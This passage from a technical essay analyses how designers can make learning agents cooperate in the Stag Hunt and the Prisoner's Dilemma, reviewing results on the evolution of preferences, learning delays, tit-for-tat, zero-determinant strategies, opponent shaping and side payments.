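Alger and Weibull, in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*, derived the sign of the stable weight for a broad class of symmetric games. If agents meet at random in a large population, any stable weight is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero if neither action affects the other's incentives. They also allow for agents that are more likely than chance to meet their own type, as relatives are. This raises the dividing line above zero. For siblings it is 1/2, so the stable weight is above 1/2 for complements and below 1/2 for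 substitutes. *A Generalization of Hamilton's Rule* (2010) expresses this as a correction to the biological rule that concern for relatives should match how closely related they are. With the correction, predicted cooperation is higher than under that rule when actions are complements and lower when they are substitutes.

Under Possajennikov's formula, the link between complements and altruism can fail in extreme cases. If k is above 2, the actions are still complements, but the stable weight, k/(2 − k), is negative. At k = 3, it is −3, so an agent cares three times as much about lowering its partner's payoff as about raising its own. It therefore lowers its action when its partner's rises, which reverses the usual pattern. Each designer then has its own agent choose a lower action so that the other agent will choose a higher one. Each designer earns 0.156, although both would earn 3 if each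 agent chose 1.

This case is unlikely to matter for trained agents. At the spiteful equilibrium, if one agent changes its action, the other responds with a change three times as large, so learners would move away from the equilibrium. Alger and Weibull exclude such cases by allowing only weights between −1 and 1.

### Partners that commit to an action

All these results assume that the partner responds. If the partner commits to a fixed action, the slope of its reply is zero, and so is θ*. Suppose that at k = 0.5 the partner always chooses 2/3, as it would if both agents were selfish. An agent with θ = 0.263 then earns its designer 0.4425, compared with 0.4444 from a selfish agent. This loss is almost as large as the gain when the partner responds. Choosing θ = 0.263 therefore makes sense only if the designer thinks the chance of meeting a responsive partner is about 50% or higher.

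A partner might well want to make such a commitment. When k is negative, a spiteful agent exploits its partner's willingness to adjust, and the partner can avoid this by refusing to adjust. Fershtman and Judd considered an early version of this problem, in which owners can also write contracts that require a manager to produce a set quantity. If one owner fixes its output at the level that two profit-maximising firms would choose, the other can do no better than to do the same. This gives the model a second equilibrium, without distorted incentives. When the firms compete on output and have equal costs, both owners prefer this equilibrium. When they compete on price, both prefer the one with distorted incentives, so the objection has less force where the designer wants a gentler agent.

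Fershtman and Judd answer that an owner who is uncertain about demand wants a manager who can respond to it, so a contract for a fixed quantity is unattractive. But such a manager will also respond to a competitor's incentives. Similarly, someone who builds a learning agent because the environment is unfamiliar may have no fixed action worth committing to.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) generalized the objection in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They allowed two types of agent in games like the worked example. One type sees its partner's preferences or commitment and plays its best response, given its own altruism or spite. The other always plays the same action, and its partner knows this.

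They proved that a caring or spiteful population is then no longer uniquely stable. At k = 0.5, agents with θ = 1/3 all choose 0.75 and earn 0.469. An agent that always chooses 0.75 earns the same, so such agents can spread. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action, 2/3, can also persist, because a rare agent with θ = 1/3 earns only 0.441 against its members, who earn 0.444 against each other.

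DiGiovanni and colleagues then added penalties for complexity. Working out a best response takes more computation than repeating one action. If agents play only one game, even a tiny penalty for this extra computation makes the fixed selfish equilibrium action the only stable strategy, which strengthens the objection.

The result can change when agents play several games. An agent with fixed actions needs a different one for each game, while an agent with a single θ can use it in all of them. In simulations with two games, populations usually settled on a shared altruistic or spiteful preference when each extra action carried a large enough penalty. In one set of simulations, k was almost zero in one game and varied in the other. Preferences were stronger when the varied k was further from zero, with altruism for positive k and spite for negative k. When it was within 0.1 of zero, the populations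 became essentially selfish, except in one case where the two games were so similar that a single fixed action served for both.

The preferences that evolved also depended on the mix of games. With k = 0.5 in half the games and −0.5 in the other half, the populations became mildly altruistic. With k = −0.75 in some games and 0.05 in the rest, they became spiteful even when the games with k = −0.75 were rare. The preferences that evolved didn't always benefit the population. When 90% of the games had k = −0.5 and the rest had k = 0.5, a high cost per action led to nearly the lowest total payoff in the simulations.

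These simulations show that altruism and spite can survive competition from fixed actions, but not that they usually will. In each experiment, DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost per action near the lowest value that almost always produced this result. They acknowledge that this cost may look unrealistically large compared with the cost of working out a best response. They reply that an agent incurs the cost of working out a best response once, when it develops a way of making decisions, but incurs the cost per action each time it has to learn and recognise a new situation.

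Complexity costs also bear on the secret handshake argument. Suppose a population earns less than it could, like the one with θ = 1/3. A new type of agent could copy the population's behaviour with ordinary members and cooperate fully with its own kind. At k = 0.5, it would earn 0.469 against ordinary members and 0.5 against its own kind, so it would spread. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya concluded in 2007 that if every possible preference can arise and agents can see each other's preferences, only populations that earn as much as they jointly can are stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that an agent needs extra complexity to treat the two kinds of partner differently. They prove that in a single game the cost of this complexity stops such agents from invading a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action, and they conjecture that a large enough cost would also protect altruistic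 and spiteful populations across several games.

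## What must the partner learn or see, and who pays meanwhile?

The theorem about Stag Hunts covers only what the pair earns after learning has settled, and the economists' rule assumes that the partner has already found its best reply. Until then, the designer's agent may be hunting the stag alone. Whether the later gains make up for its losses depends on how fast the partner learns, what it can observe and how long the two agents interact.

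### One learning path, round by round

In this version of the running example, each agent's belief is a running average of what it has seen, with the starting belief counting as ten earlier observations. The designer's agent has α = 0.5, a threshold of 1/3 and a starting belief of 0.6, as if it had seen its partner hunt six times out of ten. The selfish partner has a threshold of 2/3 and a starting belief of 0.5. An agent whose belief equals its threshold is indifferent, and in this example it forages.

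At first, the agent hunts and the partner forages. After n such rounds, the agent's belief is 6/(10 + n) and the partner's is (5 + n)/(10 + n). The partner's belief reaches 2/3 after five rounds and exceeds it after six. By then the agent's belief has fallen to 0.375, which is still above 1/3, so both hunt from round 7 on.

| Round | Agent's belief | Partner's belief | What they do | Designer's total, compared with foraging | Partner's total, compared with foraging |
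|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | Agent hunts alone | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.667 | Agent hunts alone | −12 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 0.688 | Both hunt | −11 | +1 |
| 12 | 0.524 | 0.762 | Both hunt | −6 | +6 |
| 18 | 0.630 | 0.815 | Both hunt | 0 | +12 |

The designer loses 12 points in the first six rounds, wins back one in each later round, and breaks even at round 18. If the agent had been selfish, both agents would have started below 2/3 and foraged for ever. With these payoffs, k rounds of hunting alone always put the break-even point at round 3k. (If ties went to hunting, the partner would join one round earlier and the designer would break even at round 15.)

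Only the designer loses points during the delay, since the partner earns its usual 1 point from foraging until it decides to hunt. The joint total includes the partner's gains, so it breaks even at round 12, when the designer is still 6 points down. After 100 rounds the designer is 82 points ahead and the partner 94. If the partner had also been equal-weight, both agents would have hunted from round 1 and neither would have lost any points.

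A designer who expects fewer than 18 rounds should prefer a selfish agent here. If the pairing instead has a fixed chance of ending after each round, the designer gains on average from a prosocial agent only when that chance is below about 6.5%.

### Partners that learn slowly or not at all

Against a partner that never hunts, the agent's belief drops to 1/3 after eight rounds. The agent then stops hunting, and the designer never recovers the 16 points lost. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept this limit, writing that the agent had better play selfishly if the partner isn't adaptive enough to learn to hunt.

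The designer may not know which kind of partner it faces. If the pairing lasts 50 rounds, making the agent prosocial gains the designer 32 points with the learner from the example and loses 16 with a partner that never hunts. It therefore raises the designer's expected score if the chance of meeting the learner is above 1/3. If the pairing lasts only 26 rounds, that chance has to be above 2/3.

The agents' relative learning speeds also matter. An agent learns more slowly when its starting belief counts as more observations. The table keeps the starting beliefs at 0.6 and 0.5 and varies how many observations they count for.

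| Agent's prior observations | Partner's prior observations | Rounds of hunting alone | Outcome for the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Breaks even at round 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | Breaks even at round 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | Agent gives up, 16 down |
| 20 | 20 | 11 | Breaks even at round 33 |
| 20 | Never hunts | 16 | Agent gives up, 32 down |

The agent loses little while it waits for a partner that adapts quickly to start hunting. If the partner adapts slowly, the agent must also adapt slowly, or it will stop hunting too early. But an agent that adapts slowly loses more to a partner that will never change.

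The designer loses most when the partner sometimes hunts but never learns. Suppose the partner hunts at random in 40% of rounds. The agent's estimate of that rate settles near 0.4, above its threshold of 1/3, so it keeps hunting. The designer then earns an average of 0.2 per round instead of 1, indefinitely. The same happens with any fixed hunting rate between 1/3 and 2/3, because in that range an equal-weight agent hunts and a selfish one would not.

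The guarantee of joint hunting has a similar drawback. In Panageas and Piliouras's game, an equal-weight agent has a threshold of zero, so a partner that learns will end up hunting with it. But if the partner always forages, the agent keeps hunting and earns 0 in every round instead of the 2 it would get by foraging. The partner gets 4 instead of 2, so the agent's loss doesn't show up in the joint total.

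### A partner that sees only its own rewards

In the belief model, the partner sees what the agent does. But many learning methods use only the learner's own rewards, and in the running example a forager earns 1 whether or not the other agent hunts. A partner using such a method would therefore learn nothing from six rounds in which the agent hunts alone. To learn, it has to try hunting while the agent is hunting too.

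A partner that acts at random in 5% of rounds and otherwise forages will hunt about once in 40 rounds. An agent that gives up after eight unsuccessful rounds has only an 18% chance of seeing this partner hunt even once. A designer with such a partner needs either a much more persistent agent or a partner that explores more.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates pairs of agents that learn from rewards alone. Both agents start by hunting half the time and foraging half the time, without knowing the payoffs. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action the more total reward it has received from that action. Hunting alone earns no reward, and in the main comparison hunting together earns four times as much as foraging.

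The hunting threshold in that game is only 1/4, so in the belief model two agents that start at 0.5 would hunt immediately. But when the simulated agents learned at full speed and made no mistakes, they ended up hunting only about half the time. Foraging becomes more likely each time an agent does it, since it always brings a reward, while hunting brings a reward only if both agents choose it, which at the start happens in one round out of four.

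Slowing both agents' learning to a tenth of full speed raised the share of pairs that ended up hunting to about 90%. Slowing only one agent's learning also helped. So did mistakes, up to a point. The best results came when each agent did the opposite of its choice in 20–30% of rounds.

In the table above, by contrast, a slow partner is bad for the designer because it starts out unwilling to hunt, and its slowness delays the change. The simulated agents start out undecided, so a few unlucky rounds could settle them on foraging, and slow learning gives them time to recover.

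The preprint measures where pairs end up, which doesn't fully determine what they earn. If both agents permanently make mistakes 25% of the time, a pair that always intends to hunt earns only 2.5 each per round, counting foraging as 1. Pairs that learn fast and make no mistakes earn the same on average, since half of them earn 4 and half earn 1. Slow learning doesn't permanently reduce earnings, and neither do mistakes that stop once the pair has settled.

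Neither agent in these simulations was prosocial, but the payoffs suggest that making one prosocial would reduce the advantage of foraging for that agent and leave its partner's learning just as biased towards foraging. An agent that weights both payoffs equally gets a utility of 0.5 when one agent hunts and the other forages, whichever of them is hunting. Hunting alone would therefore make it more likely to hunt again.

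### Teaching on purpose

A player that understands how its opponent learns can deliberately accept early losses. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2022) shows that a player facing a learning opponent has an incentive to teach it, and can secure at least the payoff it would get by committing to an action first. This holds even in games with two players and two actions. In the running example, that payoff is 2 per round, which the player gets by hunting until its partner joins.

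A prosocial agent can have the same effect on its partner without any such plan. It hunts because its threshold is low, so its persistence depends on α and its beliefs, not on the number of rounds left. It will hunt alone as readily in the last round of a pairing, when there are no later rounds with that partner to influence, as in the first.

Experiments suggest that people weigh the losses and gains from teaching. *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) describes four coordination games played in fixed pairs. One of the two players lost either 4 or 12 points a round by choosing the better equilibrium's action alone, and gained either 8 or 28 by reaching that equilibrium. The threshold was 0.8 in all four games, so a player who followed it and thought only about the current round would have treated them alike. The loss from teaching was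 smaller relative to the gain in each game than in the running example, where a player loses twice as much in a round alone as it gains in a round together. The paper reports that participants tried to influence their partners' actions to get out of a bad equilibrium, and that a model of their choices fit these teachers better when it included looking ahead.

Teaching isn't always good for the learner. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found that more tenacious teachers could reach their own favourite outcome at their opponents' expense. But in a symmetric Stag Hunt, both players have the same favourite outcome, so a partner loses nothing by being taught to hunt stag.

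### Strangers with hidden motives

In the previous section, preferences often helped because other players could see them, so the partner may also have to know that the agent is prosocial. Economists have also studied hidden preferences, and that case looks discouraging for a prosocial agent. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) survey the literature and conclude that evolution favours purely selfish preferences only when preferences are hidden and the population is large and mixes at random.

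Under those conditions, partners treat a rare caring agent as they would treat anyone else. Their actions are fixed from its point of view, and no agent can earn more against a fixed action than a selfish one does. In the pricing example, the caring agent therefore earns slightly less than a selfish one, as it did against a partner that had committed to its price.

*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) proves that hidden selfish preferences are at least locally stable in essentially any standard setting, if the society forms many subgroups in which people interact. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 1997) concludes that when players meet at random and evolution selects them by the payoffs of their actions, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with those payoffs.

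In a Stag Hunt, that result allows both equilibria. Alger and Weibull analyze a similar game, in which two players earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. A rare newcomer that always chooses *a* does exactly as well as everyone else if the population already plays *a*, but earns almost nothing if the population plays *b*.

The learning example shows why the newcomer has so little influence. Suppose the designer's agent meets a different forager every round, each starting with a belief of 0.5. Six hunts then give six partners one observation each, which raises each partner's belief to only 0.545. After eight rounds the agent gives up, and none of the foragers has started to hunt.

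One player can sometimes influence a large population. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) adds a single rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own encounters. Behaviour can spread from player to player, so the rational player sometimes has a reason to accept a short-term loss. But in games with two actions, the dynamics favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is foraging in the running example.

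*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares cases where players can always, sometimes or never see each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium (one in which a player would lose by deviating alone) is stable, so a foraging population can persist. If preferences are visible, it can't, because of the secret handshake described in the previous section.

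Between these extremes, the quality of information matters more than how often players get it. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilize a strict equilibrium if it fully reveals the other player's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable however often players receive it.

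Hidden altruism can also survive if selfish players have mistaken beliefs. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) uses a game in which two players take turns to stop or pass. If player 1 stops at once, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0. If player 1 passes and player 2 stops, they get 0 and 2. If both pass, player 1 can stop, which gives them 3 and 1, or pass, which gives them 2 and 4. Altruists, who maximise the joint total, always pass. Selfish players who expect the other to stop will stop at the first opportunity, so they never find out how many people would have passed.

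If a share q of the population is altruistic and everyone plays both roles equally often, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + q, so altruists do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population. That advantage depends on selfish players not experimenting. Once altruists exceed a third of the population, a selfish player 1 who tried passing would find that it earned more than stopping.

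### Why a fixed pair is different

The results on hidden preferences depend on strangers being unable to react to an individual. A partner that stays with the same agent can react to what the agent does without knowing why. The partner in the 18-round example raises its belief because it sees the agent hunt. It would have learned the same from a selfish agent with an unusually optimistic belief, or from a machine that could only hunt. Similarly, Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents have no model of each other, yet one cuts production when the other's user misreports costs.

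Relying on conduct rather than visible motives also avoids a problem with imitation. Alger and Weibull point out that if an agent benefits from being seen as a certain type, it may benefit even more from imitating that type while remaining selfish. In the learning example, an impostor would have to hunt alone for six rounds to convince the partner, giving up as much as a truly prosocial agent would. By then, hunting would also be the impostor's best reply.

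Repeated meetings can even keep cooperative motives from dying out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity* (Guttman, 2003) models a community of opportunists, who care only about their own payoffs, and reciprocators, who prefer joint cooperation to exploiting someone. In the model's only evolutionary equilibrium, both types are present and the opportunists cooperate until the last stage. Guttman's players are rational and reason about whom they might be facing, whereas a reactive learner would have to discover through its rewards that cooperation benefits it.

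Evolutionary models also measure success differently from the designer. In these models, a type succeeds by earning more than other types, so in a small group an agent can come out ahead by hurting the others. Alger and Weibull describe a bargaining example from Huck and Oechssler in which each player proposes how to split 2 points once and responds to a proposal once. Suppose that in a group of six, everyone offers 0.2 and keeps 1.8, and one member refuses such offers. The refuser averages 1.8 points and the others average 1.64, so the refuser's type spreads. But the refuser would have earned 2 by accepting, so a designer who cared only about the agent's payoff would regret the refusals. In the Stag Hunt example, by contrast, the designer's agent earns less than its partner, 182 points to 194 after 100 rounds, but it would have earned only 100 as a selfish agent.

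The advantage of a fixed pair disappears if the agents meet only once. The designer then gains nothing by influencing the partner's beliefs, so it wants its agent to hunt only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to hunt. An equal-weight agent with a belief of 0.5 will hunt anyway, which lowers the designer's expected payoff by half a point if that belief is right. Anonymity causes the same problem even over many rounds, because a partner that can't identify the agent can't connect one hunt with the next.

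Making the agent's motives visible would help more in these settings than in the running example. In Panageas and Piliouras's game, a selfish partner that could see that the agent was equal-weight would know that the agent was going to hunt, and so would hunt straight away itself. In the running example, a partner that saw α = 0.5 would learn only that the agent's threshold was 1/3, and would still have to guess what the agent believed.

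A partner trained beforehand and then frozen may still respond to what the agent does. If its fixed rule is to forage first and then copy the agent's last move, it joins the hunt in round 2 and the designer breaks even at round 3. If its rule is to forage whatever the agent does, it will never join the hunt.

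## Are there better designs than plain prosociality?

A prosocial agent cooperates because it values its partner's payoff, whether or not the partner cooperates in return. This helps in a Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a selfish partner exploits the agent. The designer could instead build an agent that cooperates only while the partner does, ties the two payoffs together, steers what the partner learns, or pays the partner to cooperate. Each alternative can protect the designer better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each needs something that plain prosociality doesn't, and some do less to bring about joint hunting in the Stag Hunt.

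### Cooperating only while the partner does

The best-known conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier example, a partner that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while one that always cooperates earns 3 in every round. Always cooperating is the partner's best choice if the chance of another round is at least 2/3.

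To learn this, the partner has to connect its actions with later rewards. Suppose it cooperates with probability q in each round. The agent copies it, so it also cooperates with probability q, which gives the partner an average of 1 + 3q − q² per round. This average increases with q, so a partner that adjusts q to raise its average learns to cooperate fully. But a partner that credits each action only with the reward from the same round always finds that defecting earns 1 or 2 points more, so it learns to defect, and the agent soon defects too.

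In the running Stag Hunt example, the same calculation gives the partner an average reward of 3q² − 2q + 1. This falls until q reaches 1/3 and then rises, so the partner learns to hunt only if it starts above 1/3. Two-thirds of evenly spread starting values meet that condition. With an equal-weight agent, half of all starting points led to joint hunting. If the partner credits actions only with the same round's reward, it must start above 2/3, and tit-for-tat then does worse than plain prosociality.

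Tit-for-tat is also bad at teaching a partner to hunt. In the example where the designer broke even at round 18, the partner needed to see the agent hunt six times. A tit-for-tat agent would hunt once, see its partner forage, and forage from then on. The designer would lose 2 points instead of 12 but would never get the later gains. The pair would start hunting together only if the partner hunted alone first.

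Copying the last move is easy in a game with two labelled actions. In a video game, cooperation consists of many moves, and there may be several ways to do it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version of tit-for-tat for such games:

1. Before the agent meets its partner, the designer trains two policies by letting copies of the agent play each other. The cooperative policy maximises the joint total, and the defecting policy comes from selfish training.
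2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure. The difference in the partner's expected reward counts as a debit.
3. When the debits add up to more than a set threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. The agent then goes back to cooperating.

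Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, without noise or errors in learning, the partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The proof assumes that the partner would lose sufficiently more from permanent mutual defection than it could gain from any single departure from cooperation.

The design was tested in Coins, a grid game in which each player earns 1 point for every coin it picks up. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

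| Agent's policy in Coins | Score when paired with a copy | Change in score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional | 63 | −16 | +33 |

The conditional agent kept most of the benefit of cooperation and was the only one of the three that gave its partner a reason to cooperate. A stricter version, which defected forever after any unexpected move, scored only 2 with a copy of itself. It treated harmless differences in play as cheating, whereas the debit system ignores moves that don't benefit the partner.

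In a further experiment, the partner was a selfish deep reinforcement learner that started from scratch. It learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the conditional agent. The conditional agent also earned more than a purely greedy one would have, so its design improved the designer's own payoff as well as the joint total. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in a version of Pong, but training was too unstable.

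The agent needs to see the partner's moves, know how the partner is rewarded and be able to simulate the game. The design also assumes that all ways of cooperating are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. If they aren't or don't, the two agents first have to agree on one. A partner that always defects briefly exploits the agent each time the agent returns to cooperation. Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) deals with games in which agents can't observe everything, and *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a graph-based tit-for-tat for dilemmas in which the players' positions differ.

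### Tying the two payoffs together

Tit-for-tat also keeps the two players' total payoffs almost equal, whatever the partner does. Let x be 1 if the agent cooperates in a round and 0 if it defects, and let y be the same for the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the agent's payoff minus the partner's is 5(y − x). The agent copies its partner, so this round's y is the next round's x, and the gap is 5 × (next x − current x). Adding up these gaps over many rounds cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the agent can never be more than 5 points behind, however long the game lasts. In the running Stag Hunt example, the limit is 2 points.

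In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that tit-for-tat belongs to a larger family, which they called zero-determinant strategies. These strategies set the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round so that the two long-run average payoffs satisfy a linear equation, whatever the partner does. In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent can ensure that it earns exactly twice as much as its partner. This is a form of extortion, because the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's by twice as much.

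*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends these strategies to games whose payoffs change from round to round. It focuses mainly on strategies that force equal payoffs, so that a partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's as well.

Their theorem turns this long-run goal into a condition on neighbouring rounds. Let λ be the chance that the game continues after each round, and let ψ be a function of the game's state and the agent's action. The long-run payoffs are equal if, in every situation, the expected gap satisfies

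gap this round = ψ(this round) − λ × ψ(next round) − (1 − λ) × ψ(first round)

The terms cancel in the sum of the gaps, as they do for tit-for-tat. For tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ψ is −5x, and the condition holds as λ approaches 1.

Instead of solving this equation, the agent adjusts two neural networks after each round, one for its strategy and one for ψ, to reduce the error in the equation. McAvoy and colleagues trained it against 100 random opponents in succession, none of which were learning. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent ended up with something close to tit-for-tat, and the possible pairs of payoffs lay close to a line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A two-state game modelled on Coins gave a similar result.

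In another game, players could cooperate fully, cooperate mildly or defect. Each player received 2 if both cooperated mildly and 1.5 if both cooperated fully. The agent that aimed for equal payoffs gave its partner a reason to cooperate mildly, although nobody had told the agent which outcome was best.

McAvoy and colleagues also paired the agent with a selfish policy gradient learner. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma was followed by several rounds with nothing at stake. Averaged over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose. In some runs the players quickly reached full cooperation, but in others the learner made little progress, even though the agent had already aligned their interests.

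This problem is worse in a Stag Hunt. In the running example, tit-for-tat makes the two players' payoffs equal, but a partner that starts with q below 1/3 still learns to forage, because each small step towards foraging raises both payoffs. The pair ends up earning 1 each instead of 2. Equal payoffs remove the conflict between the players but don't determine which equilibrium they reach. McAvoy and colleagues did not test a Stag Hunt.

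The method also requires the agent to observe both players' rewards, stick to its strategy, and leave the search for a better outcome to its partner. The experiments cover only small games in which neither player has a built-in advantage. A designer might prefer extortion to equality, but McAvoy and colleagues point out that two extortionists who meet in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both end up defecting.

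### Steering what the partner learns

Opponent shaping means choosing an agent's behaviour to influence what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method called LOLA. An ordinary learner responds only to its partner's current policy, but a LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step and tries to raise its own payoff after that step.

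Suppose each side has one number to adjust, x for the agent and y for the partner. As before, U is the designer's payoff and V is the partner's. LOLA changes x in proportion to

U_x + η × U_y × V_xy

U_x is the ordinary learner's update, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. U_y is the rate at which the designer gains as y rises, and V_xy is the rate at which a rise in x strengthens the partner's incentive to raise y. The added term resembles the economists' rule for choosing θ, but it uses one learning step by the partner instead of the partner's full best reply.

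In the running Stag Hunt example, let x be an agent's probability of hunting and y its partner's. An ordinary learner's update is 3y − 2, and LOLA's is 3y − 2 + 9ηx. If both agents hunt half the time, the ordinary learner's update is −0.5, so it hunts less. A LOLA agent hunts more if η is above 1/9, because it takes into account that its own hunting will make its partner hunt more.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with x and y as the agent's and its partner's probabilities of cooperating, the agent's update is −1 − y − η(4 − x). The added term, −η(4 − x), now pushes the agent further towards defection. A partner gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, so if the agent cooperated, its partner would learn to defect. LOLA can produce cooperation here only if the agents can respond to past moves.

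Foerster and colleagues therefore let each agent remember the previous round. In their version of the game, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. The table shows the designer's average payoff.

| | Partner is an ordinary learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is an ordinary learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

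The designer does better with LOLA whichever kind of learner the partner is. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. An ordinary partner also gained from facing a LOLA agent, its payoff rising from −1.99 to −1.54, but it gained less than the designer did.

A LOLA agent has to know its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the policy from the partner's behaviour, but in Coins, pairs that did this took coins of their own colour only about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for pairs that knew each other's policies. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each LOLA agent tries to shape its partner without accounting for the partner's attempts to shape it.

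Recent methods need less information. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network discovered its own learning rule by playing many partners in simulation. Once deployed, the agent sees only the moves, its own rewards and its own payoff table. It ranked first on average in a tournament that included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. When it trained against copies of itself, it was scored on the average of both players' payoffs, so even this design is partly prosocial. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shapes the partner's beliefs instead of its policy, much as an agent does when it hunts alone to raise its partner's confidence.

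Whether shapers cooperate or extort depends on the game and the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired a selfish shaper built from a small language model with a copy of the same model. The copy learned in the ordinary way and updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after its partner had updated five times, and it saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the partner over time.

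| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the Stag Hunt, 90% of ordinary pairs settled on hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper hunted stag. The shaper did this without any concern for its partner, because the designer's best outcome was also the partner's. In the other two games, the same method exploited the partner. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long a partner that kept learning would accept 0.10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could get at least 1 by defecting.

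Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered a shaper whose reward was the sum of both payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. So even an agent that is skilled at shaping can be exploited if its designer gives it the wrong goal. When they instead gave the shaper its highest reward for mutual cooperation, both agents cooperated and the partner earned 2.86. The designer's real payoff would have been about the same, less than the 3.96 from exploiting the partner, but the joint total was higher.

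Two shapers may push each other into cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt to their partner during a 100-round game. When an agent trained against such a partner whose weights were frozen, it learned to extort the partner. But when two extortionists continued training against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. These agents kept learning, whereas the extortionists that McAvoy and colleagues describe defect because their strategies are fixed.

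This cooperation depended on how the agents had trained. Each agent played half its games against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. Agents that trained only with other learners, or were told their partner's type, ended up defecting. A designer can train its own agent this way, but it can't ensure that the partner was too.

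One recent form of shaping looks very much like prosociality with an adjustable weight. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a method called Advantage Alignment, which also works with more than two agents. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. The method replaces the agent's own advantage with

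own advantage + θ × partner's advantage

Here θ is proportional to the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages in that game. The agent favours actions that help its partner if the game has gone well for it (θ is positive) and actions that hurt its partner if the game has gone badly (θ is negative). The altruism ratio therefore depends on how the game has gone for the agent, though the agent still needs an estimate of its partner's advantage.

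### Paying the partner

An agent can also change its partner's incentives by giving away some of its own payoff. In the running Stag Hunt example, the agent could promise to give its partner 2.1 points whenever the partner hunts alone. A lone hunt would then earn the partner 1.1 instead of −1, slightly more than the 1 it gets from foraging, so hunting would be better for the partner whatever the agent does. The promise would also lower the selfish agent's hunting threshold from 2/3 to about 0.39, because foraging beside a hunter would now earn it 2.1 points less. The agent would give nothing away once both hunt.

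This insurance suits a partner that learns only from its own rewards. With the earlier partner, which hunted only about once in 40 rounds, the designer would at first lose about 2 points every 40 rounds. An agent that hunted alone to attract the same partner would lose 2 points in nearly every round.

Payments can work in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. If the agent always defects but pays its partner 1.1 points for cooperating, the partner earns 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The designer gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, compared with 1 under mutual defection. The partner gains only 0.1 points, so a partner that understood the situation might refuse to cooperate until the agent offered more.

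Both schemes need a way to transfer payoffs and a reliable record of what the partner did. The designer also has to know the payoffs well enough to set the right transfer amount, and the partner has to trust the promise or have time to learn that the agent keeps it.

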